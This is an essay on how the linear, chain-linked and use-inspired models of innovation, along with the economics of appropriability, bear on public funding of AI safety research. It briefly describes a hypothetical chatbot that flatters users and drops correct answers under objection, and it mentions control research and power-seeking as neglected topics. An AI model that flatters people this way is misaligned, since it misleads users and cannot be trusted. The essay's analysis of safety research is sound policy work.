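# Innovation models in arguments over public funding of foundational and applied AI safety research

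## What are the three models of innovation, and what is being funded?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A government with a fixed budget for this work chooses mainly among theorists, safety teams inside AI companies, and public-interest research institutes. Arguments over this choice often rest on the older question of how research leads to working technology. Since 1945, scholars and officials have answered that question with a linear model, a chain-linked model, and the idea of use-inspired basic research.

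### The recipients and their work

Theorists do mathematical or conceptual research on alignment that does not depend on experiments with the newest models. Their work includes a design for "guaranteed safe" AI. The essay *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* summarises the design as a combination of a model of the environment in which an AI system will work, a specification of what counts as safe there, and a verifier that checks the model against the specification.

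Company safety teams build, test and improve safeguards on their employers' systems. A familiar product of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred.

A public-interest research institute is a government or non-profit body with its own staff and a public mission, separate from universities and companies. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests frontier models (the most capable of their day) and has planned a series of safety-case sketches for models more advanced than existing ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, says AISI's alignment team both works on safety cases and funds alignment research.

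Basic research, also called foundational research, aims to understand something, whether or not anyone has a use in view, and theorists are not the only people who do it. Applied research aims to solve a particular practical problem, and development turns existing knowledge into a working product or process. For example, asking how language models store facts is basic research, looking for a way to stop them from inventing legal citations is applied research, and building a method that works into next month's release is development. The science-policy scholars Narayanamurti and Odumosu, quoted in Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2023), describe research as an "unscheduled" quest whose outcome nobody can predict, and development as work with a defined outcome and a deadline. By that distinction, a ministry that signs a contract for a tested safeguard by a fixed date is buying development,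 even if it calls the programme research.

Companies do all of these things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists among its open research questions what its models are "thinking" when they produce an answer, which is among the most basic questions about AI. Across the United States, businesses now rival universities in performing basic research, according to the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026). Deciding to fund basic research therefore does not settle who should receive the money.

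### The linear model

*Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) is usually cited for the linear model. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the American wartime research office, wrote it after President Roosevelt asked him how the government should support science in peacetime. The model now associated with him has four steps. Basic researchers look for general knowledge, applied researchers look for practical uses for it, developers turn the promising uses into products or processes, and manufacturers or operators put those to work. Each step depends on the one before it, and later steps do not influence earlier ones.

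Historians dispute whether Bush held this view. Edgerton argues in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy* that the model does not appear in Bush's report and that academics invented it in the 1980s.

Bush did write that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress". The political scientist Donald Stokes set this beside Bush's claim that basic researchers work without thought of practical ends, and that applied work drives out pure work when the two are mixed. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes points out that many readers took the phrase about practical ends as a definition of basic research, although Bush defined it by its search for general laws.

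The two claims support different advice. If basic research sets the pace, a government that wants more technology should fund more basic research. If applied work drives out basic research, the government should also house basic research somewhere separate, such as a university, and let the researchers choose their own questions. Stokes sees the first piece of advice in the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Budgets rose for almost every branch of science, not just rocketry, on the theory that future technological surprises would then come from America.

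### The chain-linked model

In 1986, the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg published a rival account, *An Overview of Innovation*, which puts design where the linear model has science. Its central chain starts with a potential market, then moves to an invention or a new arrangement of known components, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally distribution and marketing. Feedback connects every link. A failed test sends the designers back a step, and users' complaints shape the next version of the product.

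Science runs alongside this chain, and designers draw on it in stages. Kline and Rosenberg give the example of an engineer who wants a car engine to burn a leaner mixture, which requires fuel and air to mix almost molecule by molecule. The engineer first asks whether a known device will do the job, then asks colleagues, then reads the literature, then consults experts in the field. Research starts only if all of these fail, because it is slow and expensive. In the model, new science can also lead directly to new products, as it did with semiconductors and lasers. Such cases are rare but can create whole industries. Products also contribute to science when they become instruments. Pasteur's work, for example, depended on the microscope.

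The chain-linked model leaves more room for basic research than its emphasis on design suggests. Kline and Rosenberg write that the science designers need at the start of the chain is often "indistinguishable from pure academic science". They also argue that how designers use a science depends heavily on how mature it is. Designers can apply a predictive science such as mechanics directly, but when the science cannot predict results, they must repeatedly build, test and redesign. Engineers still developed the combustion chambers of jet engines this way in the 1980s, at great cost, and Kline and Rosenberg thought a more predictive science would have made development much cheaper. AI developers today seem to be in a similar position, since they can train and test a model but cannot work out most of its behaviour beforehand. Someone who fully accepts the chain-linked model could therefore still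 favour a large programme of basic research on AI, to make each later redesign less dependent on trial and error.

The model applies only partly to AI safety. Kline and Rosenberg wrote about commercial innovation and explicitly excluded military work. They judge a design's success by how it does in the market, but the people harmed when an AI system fails are not always the ones who bought it.

### Use-inspired basic research

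In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes objected to the idea that research lies on a single line from basic to applied. Louis Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at a fundamental level, but he also wanted to stop wine from spoiling and sheep from dying of anthrax, so his work would belong at both ends of the line.

Stokes asked whether a piece of research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. The yes-or-no answers form a two-by-two grid. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom sought understanding with no immediate use in mind, so it is pure basic research. Thomas Edison's work on electric light is pure applied research. When Edison noticed a strange effect in a heated filament, he wrote it down and kept working on the lamp; had he followed it up, he might have shared in the discovery of the electron. Louis Pasteur's mature work had both aims,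 and Stokes called it use-inspired basic research. Stokes did not name the fourth cell, for research with neither aim, but he insisted that some research belongs there.

The grid sorts research by motive, whereas the linear and chain-linked models describe an order of events. Stokes also gave a looser account of how events unfold. Scientific understanding and technical know-how each advance largely on their own, sometimes one pushes the other, and use-inspired research often connects them. His example is Irving Langmuir, who grew curious about the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was making. Langmuir's study of them won him a Nobel Prize and gave the company valuable patents.

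Sorting research by motive also depends heavily on who does the sorting. Sönmez places AI research in Edison's cell, but Kratsios counts the computational study of protein folding, which relied heavily on AI and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, among Pasteur's modern successors.

### A chatbot that flatters its users

A hypothetical case shows where the innovation models differ. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot flatters people, praising weak business plans and abandoning correct answers as soon as a user objects. One plausible cause is that the people who compared answers tended to prefer the agreeable ones, so training on their preferences made the chatbot more agreeable, whether or not it was right.

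On the linear model, the remedy begins with a general theory of the conditions under which a system that learns from human approval will end up truthful instead of merely pleasing. Applied researchers then devise training methods that meet those conditions, and the company builds the best of them into a release. On this view, the money should go to theorists, who may never have seen this chatbot.

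In the chain-linked model, innovation begins with the team that found the chatbot flattering its users. The team rewrites the instructions for the people who compare answers, retrains the chatbot, tests it, releases it to a few users and watches. If the flattery persists, the team asks colleagues, reads the literature and calls outside experts. Research starts only when all this has failed, and it addresses the question that the failed redesigns exposed. The natural recipient of funding is the company's safety team, because it does the redesign and testing. But people who enjoy flattery do not complain about it, so the chatbot may look like a success in the market. Someone would have to provide a different signal, such as a public test that scores chatbots for flattery, and an institute could do that at least as credibly as the company.

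A funder who thinks in Stokes's terms would start from the fault but look for a fundamental question behind it, such as whether the chatbot internally distinguishes what is true from what the user would like to hear. This is a problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and how that produces its behaviour. An answer would help with flattery and probably with other kinds of dishonesty. Such work seems to suit an institute that has access to models and no release date to meet, and Kratsios credits national laboratories and federally funded research centres with a long record of use-inspired research. But Stokes's grid does not specify that an institute should do the work, and Langmuir did his at General Electric.

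The flattery case also shows a gap in the grid. *Science: A Long Wave*, an essay from CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, criticises Stokes for never asking "use for whom?" A chatbot that keeps users talking by praising them is useful to its maker, but not necessarily to the users.

| Model | Who moves first | Recipient it suggests | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
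| Linear | A researcher seeking general understanding | Theorists | Safeguards that work keep arriving with no recent basic result behind them, and the theory comes afterwards |
| Chain-linked | A designer responding to a need or a fault | Company safety teams | Rounds of redesign keep failing until research that began far from any product supplies the cure |
| Use-inspired | A researcher who picks a basic question because of a practical problem | Institutes, though companies and universities also qualify | Research chosen for its use yields no more understanding or better safeguards than curiosity and plain engineering do separately |

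### From a description to a budget

Even if one of these models were correct, a government would still not know whom to fund. The economic argument for public funding concerns what private firms leave undone, not the order in which the steps of innovation happen. If the remedy for flattery begins with the company's own team, the company may well pay for it, and a public grant would then add little. Kline and Rosenberg themselves justify government subsidy by cost and risk, since some projects are so uncertain and so expensive at the start that no single firm will take them on.

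American policy in 2026 is a good example. Kratsios declares that the linear model "no longer holds" and cites Stokes with approval. Yet in a budget memorandum annexed to the same report, he and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, tell agencies to raise the share of foundational research, which they define as both basic and use-inspired work, relative to later-stage development. Agencies that want to expand development significantly must explain why it would not happen without federal money. Pirtle (2026), in *A better mythology for science?*, finds the old hierarchy surviving here, with science upstream and engineering downstream. The memorandum's language supports him, since it repeatedly says that foundational fields "underpin" technologies. But its main argument for the preference is compatible with all three models. Kratsios and Vought argue that private firms cannot easily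 capture the returns on foundational research, because those returns come late and spread widely.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what the companies are likely to work on, lists other considerations for governments and philanthropists deciding what to fund: how promising an approach is, whether it has other benefits, whether it might do harm, and whether a given institution is well placed to do or fund it. The review suggests that universities may be especially well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Models of innovation don't supply this judgement, which is about skills and structures.

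Models of innovation have also served as bargaining tools. By Stokes's account, American scientists in 1945 wanted to keep federal money but reduce federal control. Bush's plan for a single, largely self-governing research foundation failed in Washington, but his ideas about basic research then achieved much of what the plan was meant to achieve.

The models are harder to observe in AI safety than this history might suggest. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* names Stokes and builds its proposal on his idea, but the other two models seem to appear mostly as premises that nobody names. Hardly anyone would claim the linear model as their own because, as Edgerton observes, historians and policy analysts alike have regarded it as a very bad idea.

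Readers may have to infer a funder's model of innovation from how it organises a programme. ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, originally planned to make its call for work on applications the last in its AI safety programme. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency responded to feedback by moving that call up to second, straight after theory, so that the people working on applications could inform "use-inspired assessments and requirements" earlier. The original plan looks linear, while the revision lets users correct the design early, much as Kline and Rosenberg would advise. "Use-inspired" is also Stokes's term, but he used it to describe basic research, not requirements. All these labels are inferred from the order of ARIA's calls, which is weaker evidence of what the agency believes about innovation than a plain statement would be.

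## Which safety research will companies not pay for?

The standard view among economists since about 1960 has been that firms spend too little on research whose benefits they cannot keep. Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, made the argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Albuquerque explains in *Apresentação* (2008), an introduction to a reprint of the paper, that Nelson thought a society relying on firms alone would get too little basic research, because the results are unpredictable and much of their value goes to people who paid nothing. Nelson also described a firm that sees strong demand for an invention but does not attempt it because too much of the science is missing and the expected costs exceed the expected income. If the missing knowledge is cheap to get, the firm may pay for an applied research project. Otherwise, it does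 not attempt the invention until somebody else does the science.

Three years later, Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why markets handle research badly. Research is risky, and insurers cannot take over the risk, since an inventor who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they see it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents help only in part. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that some metal resists high heat. Anyone who then examines chemically similar metals is using that result, but no workable patent law could make them pay for it. A finding also costs almost nothing to reuse, so the best price for society is close to zero, and at that price the firm earns nothing from its research.

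Arrow expected firms to underinvest in all research, and especially in basic research, because its results are useful mainly to other researchers. Economists predict only that firms will fund less basic research than society would want. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a review of American government support for computing research, points out that firms do fund some basic research, for example to keep up with a field, find ideas for products, or work out what their rivals are doing. A firm that employs no researchers may not understand even freely available findings.

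### A rule for public money

Let V be a project's total value to society, c its cost, and a the share of V that the firm paying for it can capture. The firm goes ahead if aV > c, while society gains from the project if V > c. Public money therefore adds something when V > c > aV, because the project is then worth doing but unprofitable for the firm.

Two hypothetical projects are each worth 100 and cost 20. One is a tool for finding faults in a company's own models, with a = 0.3. The company would get back 30, so it will build the tool anyway, and a grant would mostly replace the company's own money. The other is a theorem that any developer can read and use, with a = 0.05. The company would get back only 5, so it won't fund the theorem, and a grant would pay for something that would not otherwise exist.

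Another reason a is low for safety research is that an AI company can escape much of the harm its research would prevent, whereas Nelson and Arrow were concerned with firms that miss out on some of the benefits of their research. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, preventing $1 billion of harm on average. If paying out $20 billion would bankrupt the company, its own expected saving is only $200 million, even if courts hold it fully liable. Now suppose four similar companies copy the safeguard for free. The value to society rises to $5 billion, but the company that developed it still saves only $200 million, so a falls to 0.04. If the safeguard costs $500 million to develop, no company will develop it alone, even though it is worth ten times that to society.

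The probabilities here are invented, but the $20 billion comes from Trout (2025), who treats it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout judged that the largest technology companies could pay that much and that several AI start-ups might not, based on company finances from mid-2025, which have dated quickly. Trout also came to think that bankruptcy mattered less than competition. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts wins customers, so competition pushes companies to fix frequent, visible faults. Protection against a rare catastrophe gives no reliable advantage over a competitor, and a start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind this year than about a catastrophe.

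Companies could also fund the research jointly, without a grant. If the five companies in the example split the $500 million, they would save $1 billion between them and would have a good reason to go ahead. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, ideally through a mutual (an insurer that its customers own), partly because this would force companies into such a joint venture. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper, and concedes that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products.

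Governments could also try to raise a directly by giving companies stronger rights over what they discover. But Arrow recognized that the better a firm is at capturing the value of its knowledge, the fewer people get to use it. Secrecy, for example, raises a but lowers V. This is a worse problem for a safeguard than for a cheaper way of making steel, because every competitor without the safeguard keeps running a more dangerous system.

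### Low appropriability is not the same as basic research

Research whose value firms cannot capture is not necessarily basic, though it is easy to assume so. Economists sometimes build this link into their models. In *Basic Research Spillovers, Innovation Policy and Growth*, basic research benefits firms within and across industries, while applied research produces innovations in the industry it targets. The link may well hold on average, but using it to pick projects would include basic research whose value firms can capture and miss applied research whose value they cannot.

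Firms can sometimes own basic findings. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a natural phenomenon, but in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006) he admitted that he had been wrong. One of his examples is a patent on an antibody that recognises a particular molecule on the surface of stem cells. The patent also covered other antibodies that recognise the same molecule, which in effect gave its holder ownership of the molecule. Nelson thinks such patents are bad for science and technology, but they show that a can be high for a finding whose main use is in further research.

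Applied work can have a very low a. Technical standards, for example, become valuable only when many firms share them, and no single firm has much reason to pay for designing one that everyone else will use for free. Agricultural research is another example. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits publicly funded applied research with enormous payoffs in several civilian technologies and singles out American agriculture. Arrow also listed agriculture, medicine and aeronautics as applied fields in which governments had long paid for research.

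In Arrow's model, the share of the gain that an inventor collects depends on the size of the invention, even when the invention is entirely practical. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, competition keeps its price at $10, and an inventor finds a way to make it for $8. The inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of $2, so the price stays at $10 and the inventor collects the whole gain. If the new method instead cuts the cost to $1, the inventor might earn the most with a royalty of $6, which lowers the price to $7 and increases sales. Buyers then save $3 on every unit, which the inventor doesn't collect. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

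### What the companies have published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is the best available test on AI safety. It counts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, based on a search of the companies' websites and a large preprint server. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked at one of the companies, and places each of the resulting 80 papers in the single category that fits best. It also assesses whether each category of work would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

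| Research | Papers | What encourages or discourages companies |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | It makes products much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | It attracts technical staff and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | It opens up uses that demand high reliability |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them |
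| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Some remedies would make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | It makes products more dependable, but some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | It is slow and does little for current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | It may help to satisfy regulators |
| Model organisms (simple systems built to show a dangerous trait) | 1 | It may bring bad publicity, regulation or legal liability |
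| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | Nobody can easily say whose system caused a failure |
| Control (limiting harm from a system that may be misaligned) | 0 | It has little publicity value |

Human feedback, at the top of the table, fits the rule well. It accounts for 39 per cent of the papers and has done more than any other safety technique to make chatbots pleasant to use.

Whether research is basic or applied predicts the counts much less well. Mechanistic interpretability, which is about as basic as AI research gets, comes second. Model organisms and interactions between AI systems both lend themselves to practical experiments, yet they are at the bottom along with safety by design, which is foundational. In all the neglected categories, a company would gain little from doing the work, or might even suffer for it.

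This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. The reviewers could see the paper counts when they judged the companies' incentives, so their judgments are not independent predictions. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and the reviewers suspect that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Companies have good reason to keep robustness research private, because publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it. The search rules also missed relevant work, including Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. A zero in the table means only that no paper met the criteria, and some of these companies were certainly doing related work.

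The reviewers expected three areas to remain neglected without outside money: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They were tentative about this, noting that Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue the work against their commercial interest. They were more hopeful about control, which they expected companies to take up if researchers elsewhere first showed that it was promising. Such companies would be acting like Nelson's firm, which waits for somebody else to supply the missing knowledge. A modest grant at the right moment could make a project attractive enough for companies to pay for the rest, and the public funder should then move on. Because companies can take up neglected topics in this way, any list of them goes out of date, and a government using this one in 2026 would need to repeat the count.

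The rule treats V as fixed, but the value of a safety evaluation depends partly on who designs it. Companies have reasons to pay for evaluations, so aV > c may well hold, and a public funder following the rule would not fund them. But a company also has reasons to design tests that its own models will pass. Outside firms that sell evaluations to AI companies have a similar problem, because their customers may prefer easier tests. The reviewers therefore recommend public or philanthropic support for evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them.

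### Is safety research "primary" research?

Economists usually justify public grants for what Trout calls primary research by pointing to its large spillovers and high upfront costs. Trout argues that some safety research belongs in this category. Much safety work makes small improvements to established techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies already pay for that. Other work would require scientific discoveries, especially the attempt to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Nobody knows how much of each kind the world will need.

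Trout argues that plenty of primary research remains to be done because the relevant fields are young. Mechanistic interpretability began in earnest only around 2020, and research on control and on testing for dangerous capabilities is younger still. Trout infers from this that companies are probably doing too little exploratory work. This inference is weaker than it seems, because although a young field may have many discoveries left, companies will still pay for them if they expect to benefit, as the interpretability papers suggest they sometimes do.

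Trout's evidence on rare catastrophes is more direct. OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control future superhuman systems, and journalists have reported that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. However, the survey measures what researchers want, and they might want more safety research even if companies captured all of its value.

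Competition can also produce too much research of some kinds. The National Research Council describes firms that duplicate each other's work because they want the same prize, or that pay heavily to finish a few months before a rival. It concludes that underinvestment is probably still the larger problem overall, and that governments should look more closely at which research they fund. In AI safety, three companies refining their own versions of the same feedback technique may similarly be spending more on it than society needs, while nobody studies how their systems interact.

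### How much money is involved?

Existing figures cover AI in general, so they are of little use for estimating spending on safety. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House by experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts private AI investment by American firms at an estimated $109.1 billion in 2024. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI alone spent more than $5 billion on research and development that year, over half its budget.

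Total private spending on safety would be hard to estimate reliably even with full access to the companies' accounts because, as Trout observes, spending on safety is difficult to separate from spending on product quality. For example, counting reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety would make the total far larger, and there are defensible reasons either to include it or to leave it out.

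Public programmes are easier to measure because they have budgets. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which backs work on mathematical guarantees. That is roughly 1.5 per cent of the OpenAI figure, but the OpenAI figure is one company's entire research budget, so comparing it with a single programme cannot show how public and private safety spending compare. It does show that a public funder can dominate a neglected area with a sum that is very small for a frontier AI company. £59 million is a lot of money for safety by design but might change very little if spent on human feedback.

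### How officials and their advisers justify the spending

In April 2025 the American government asked the public how it should rewrite its national plan for AI research and development. In the request, published in the Federal Register, officials made an economic argument close to Arrow's. They wrote that industry concentrates on near-term applications, while some important areas need long-term investment with uncertain commercial payoffs. They asked for research priorities that companies were unlikely to address.

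The officials then called for government to prioritise "foundational research", but their examples include applied work on AI for government services, critical infrastructure and military cyber operations, as well as new mathematical foundations for AI. The list makes much more sense as research that companies might not fund than as basic research. Safety does not appear on it by name, and the nearest entry is research into "AI standards, security and reliability".

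The White House was more specific in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for research on interpretability, control and robustness. In the 2024 count, interpretability and robustness were among the companies' most published subjects, with 19 and 10 papers, while control had none. This suggests that, for a funder looking only for neglected work, the case for funding control was much stronger than for the other two.

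The CNAS experts also recommended interpretability and robustness, and their reasoning shows why a popular topic might still deserve public funding. Their summary called for federal money for research that companies lack commercial incentives to prioritise or publish. A company may do excellent work on robustness without publishing it, which makes its own product safer but doesn't help other developers. Arrow worried about this underuse of knowledge. A public grant can require publication, although that would be unwise for some defences against attack. The CNAS experts also had in mind government agencies, including those responsible for national security, that need to understand the AI systems they rely on. Companies selling mostly to the public may not meet that need, even if they publish many interpretability papers.

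In the April 2025 request, officials also argued from history, writing that neural networks and reinforcement learning "originated from government-funded research before becoming commercially viable". This follows the linear model, in which public research comes first and products come afterwards. The economic argument does not depend on this history, because who paid for the early work on neural networks does not determine whether companies fund enough valuable research today. The order of events also does not show what would have happened without the grants, or how much of the eventual technology came from the original research rather than from decades of later engineering.

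## What do studies that trace innovations back to research show?

Officials who point to the government grants behind neural networks are arguing from one success. In the 1960s and 1970s, three American teams gathered broader evidence. Each traced a set of successful technologies back to the research they drew on and counted how much of it was basic. The basic share ranged from almost none to more than two thirds.

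### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department conducted the first of these studies, *Project Hindsight* (1969). The department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and critics were asking whether it could instead rely on research that civilian agencies such as NASA already funded. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo, two naval mines and a transport aircraft. For each system, teams of scientists and engineers identified knowledge that its predecessor had not used, then traced that knowledge to its origin. They excluded anything from before 1945 and had about three months per system.

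The teams counted "events", in which somebody has a new idea and people then examine or test it. They documented 710, which they estimated was between a third and a half of what a longer search would have found. They classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science, which means research to extend knowledge with no assigned problem.

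Some other results fit the chain-linked model closely. In over 85 per cent of the technological events, a group working on an application had defined the problem first. About 41 per cent of the events behind the Lance missile, and about 60 per cent of those behind the Minuteman II missile, happened after the missile's development had started. In at least three systems, development went ahead on mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. The Hindsight report blames engineers who extrapolated too optimistically from experience and then needed new research to complete the work.

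Basic research still contributed in ways that the 0.3 per cent figure doesn't count. Many of the systems relied on the same four bodies of science: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew the design engineers' problems in detail, so Stokes would probably have called much of it use-inspired. Undirected science also contributed through education, because engineers had learned Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations at university. The project's director, Raymond Isenson, doubted that anyone ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. The department conceded in its preface that the study did not examine the role of basic science.

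Hindsight also found that universities, companies and military laboratories each produced useful events roughly in proportion to the money they received, and that no type of organisation was significantly more efficient than the others. When universities produced very useful science, they had tied it closely to engineering, as at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Instrumentation Laboratory.

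### Two replies from science

Early results from Hindsight circulated in 1966 and caused controversy. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, paid the IIT Research Institute to conduct its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (trapping unstable molecules in a frozen solid to study them).

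TRACES sorted the events that led to each innovation into mission-oriented research, development, and "nonmission" research, which was done without a particular application in view. It traced some innovations back to the 1850s. Nonmission research made up about 70 per cent of the events and peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

In 1976 the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine, with support from the National Heart and Lung Institute, a government funder. They took ten advances in treating heart and lung disease since 1945 and identified 529 key articles behind them, some from well before the war. According to *From bedside to bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2010), Comroe and Dripps classed 62 per cent of the key articles as basic research and found that 41 per cent were not clinically oriented when they appeared.

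If 62 per cent of the articles were basic and only 41 per cent lacked a clinical aim, then between 21 and 59 per cent were basic research with a clinical aim. A reader who sees only the 62 per cent could easily take it as support for leaving scientists to follow their curiosity, but a good part of that research may have been use-inspired work that Stokes would have put in the same cell as Pasteur's.

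Grant and colleagues tried to check the result by sorting papers by the journal that published them, on a scale from clinical observation to basic research. Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, objected in *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) that the journal is a poor guide to a paper's content. The group also published an email in which Grant said he had come to believe the measure was "too crude", though he knew of no other way to do this with bibliographic data.

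### Why the counts disagree

Most of the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES probably comes from how far back each study went. TRACES begins the history of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. A search limited to the last 20 years of that history would have missed the first 35 years of it.

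The table below describes an imaginary component that reached the market in 1965. The numbers are invented to produce results close to those of the two studies.

| Period | Basic research events | Applied and engineering events | Basic share if the count starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1895–1914 | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 1915–1934 | 18 | 0 | 64% |
| 1935–1944 | 12 | 2 | 44% |
| 1945–1954 | 1 | 6 | 11% |
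| 1955–1965 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

How much credit scientists get depends on how far back a study looks. Tracing innovations back to 1945 suggests that engineers did nearly all the work, while going back to 1895 suggests that scientists did most of it. Both conclusions are historically accurate, and no start date is the correct one, since a study that goes back far enough can credit every electrical device to Maxwell.

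Hindsight's comparison with older equipment had a similar effect to its short window. The teams looked only for what a new missile had and the old one lacked, so they left out all the science that the two shared. This is a sensible way to find out what the next missile will need, but not what missiles depend on in general. Hindsight's leaders considered comparisons over longer periods, such as between a military radio of 1966 and one of 1916, but thought the work would be far harder because almost every part had changed.

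The results also depend on how each study defined and classified events. Hindsight's definition included the testing of an idea, so its teams could easily miss theory that nobody had turned into hardware. The TRACES definition favored undirected research. On a strict reading, a chemist at a telephone company who studies magnetic materials in general, hoping to find something useful, is doing nonmission research because the work has no specific application. A Hindsight team might well have called the same work directed. Both studies also gave every event equal weight, so a new theory of magnetism counted the same as a better seal on a torpedo.

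These studies involve many judgements, and each sponsor got an answer it could use. The Defense Department reported that it had paid, directly or indirectly, for 95 per cent of the knowledge in its weapons, although other agencies and industry accounted for about 40 per cent of the relevant research spending. The report's preface immediately adds that the department will keep asking for the resources it needs. Work sponsored by the NSF concluded that innovation rests mainly on the kind of research the agency funds. None of this proves bad faith, and the Defense Department reaffirmed its support for basic science in the same preface. But the percentages depend too heavily on the judgements behind them to be a sound basis for setting budgets.

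### Following grants forward

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, instead started from grants and traced what followed, so their data include research that led nowhere. They studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Each NIH institute ranks its applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are similar in quality, so a research area with more applications just above it gets a windfall for reasons that have little to do with its promise. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate the effects of extra funding.

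The data cover 153,076 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2005 and patents granted up to 2012. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms, or about one for every two or three grants. Over half of the resulting patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. The count includes related patents that do not cite NIH-funded work, so it also tests for crowding out. If public money had merely replaced the firms' own efforts, total patenting would not have risen.

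The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.3 patents. A simpler comparison that does not rely on windfalls gives a much more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, but it is more open to the objection that the NIH puts money where discoveries are already likely. Azoulay and colleagues also estimate that $10 million in grants might lead to about $23 million in drug sales, but they do not convert this into a rate of return because too much of the calculation is guesswork.

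In a related paper, Li, Azoulay and Sampat compared basic grants with applied ones. The two kinds led to patents about equally often, according to a news report on the paper, *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017). If that is right, a funder who wants commercial results from medical research learns little from whether a proposal is labelled basic or applied. The distinction also did little to predict which safety topics AI companies publish on.

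### Papers and people

Universities produce papers, patented inventions and trained researchers. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which of these three outputs established companies respond to. They followed 3,372 listed American firms between 1980 and 2015 and measured how much university output was relevant to each, for example by comparing the text of PhD dissertations with the text of the firm's patents. A promising field can attract universities and companies at the same time, which can make it look as though one influenced the other. To address this problem, they used changes in federal research budgets that they could predict from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees responsible for those budgets.

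When the supply of relevant PhDs rose by one standard deviation, a firm's patents rose by about 53 per cent and its scientific publications by about 22 per cent. A one-standard-deviation rise in university patents reduced the firm's own patents by about 51 per cent and its publications by about 33 per cent, perhaps because start-ups used the university inventions to compete with it. A standard deviation is a very large change here; 10 per cent more relevant PhDs went with roughly 3 per cent more patents. More published papers, on their own, had little effect on any of the outcomes measured.

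This complicates the economic argument for public research. Nelson and Arrow assumed that anyone could use a published finding at almost no cost, but Arora and colleagues conclude that companies mostly use science after it has been turned into an invention or when a new employee brings it with them.

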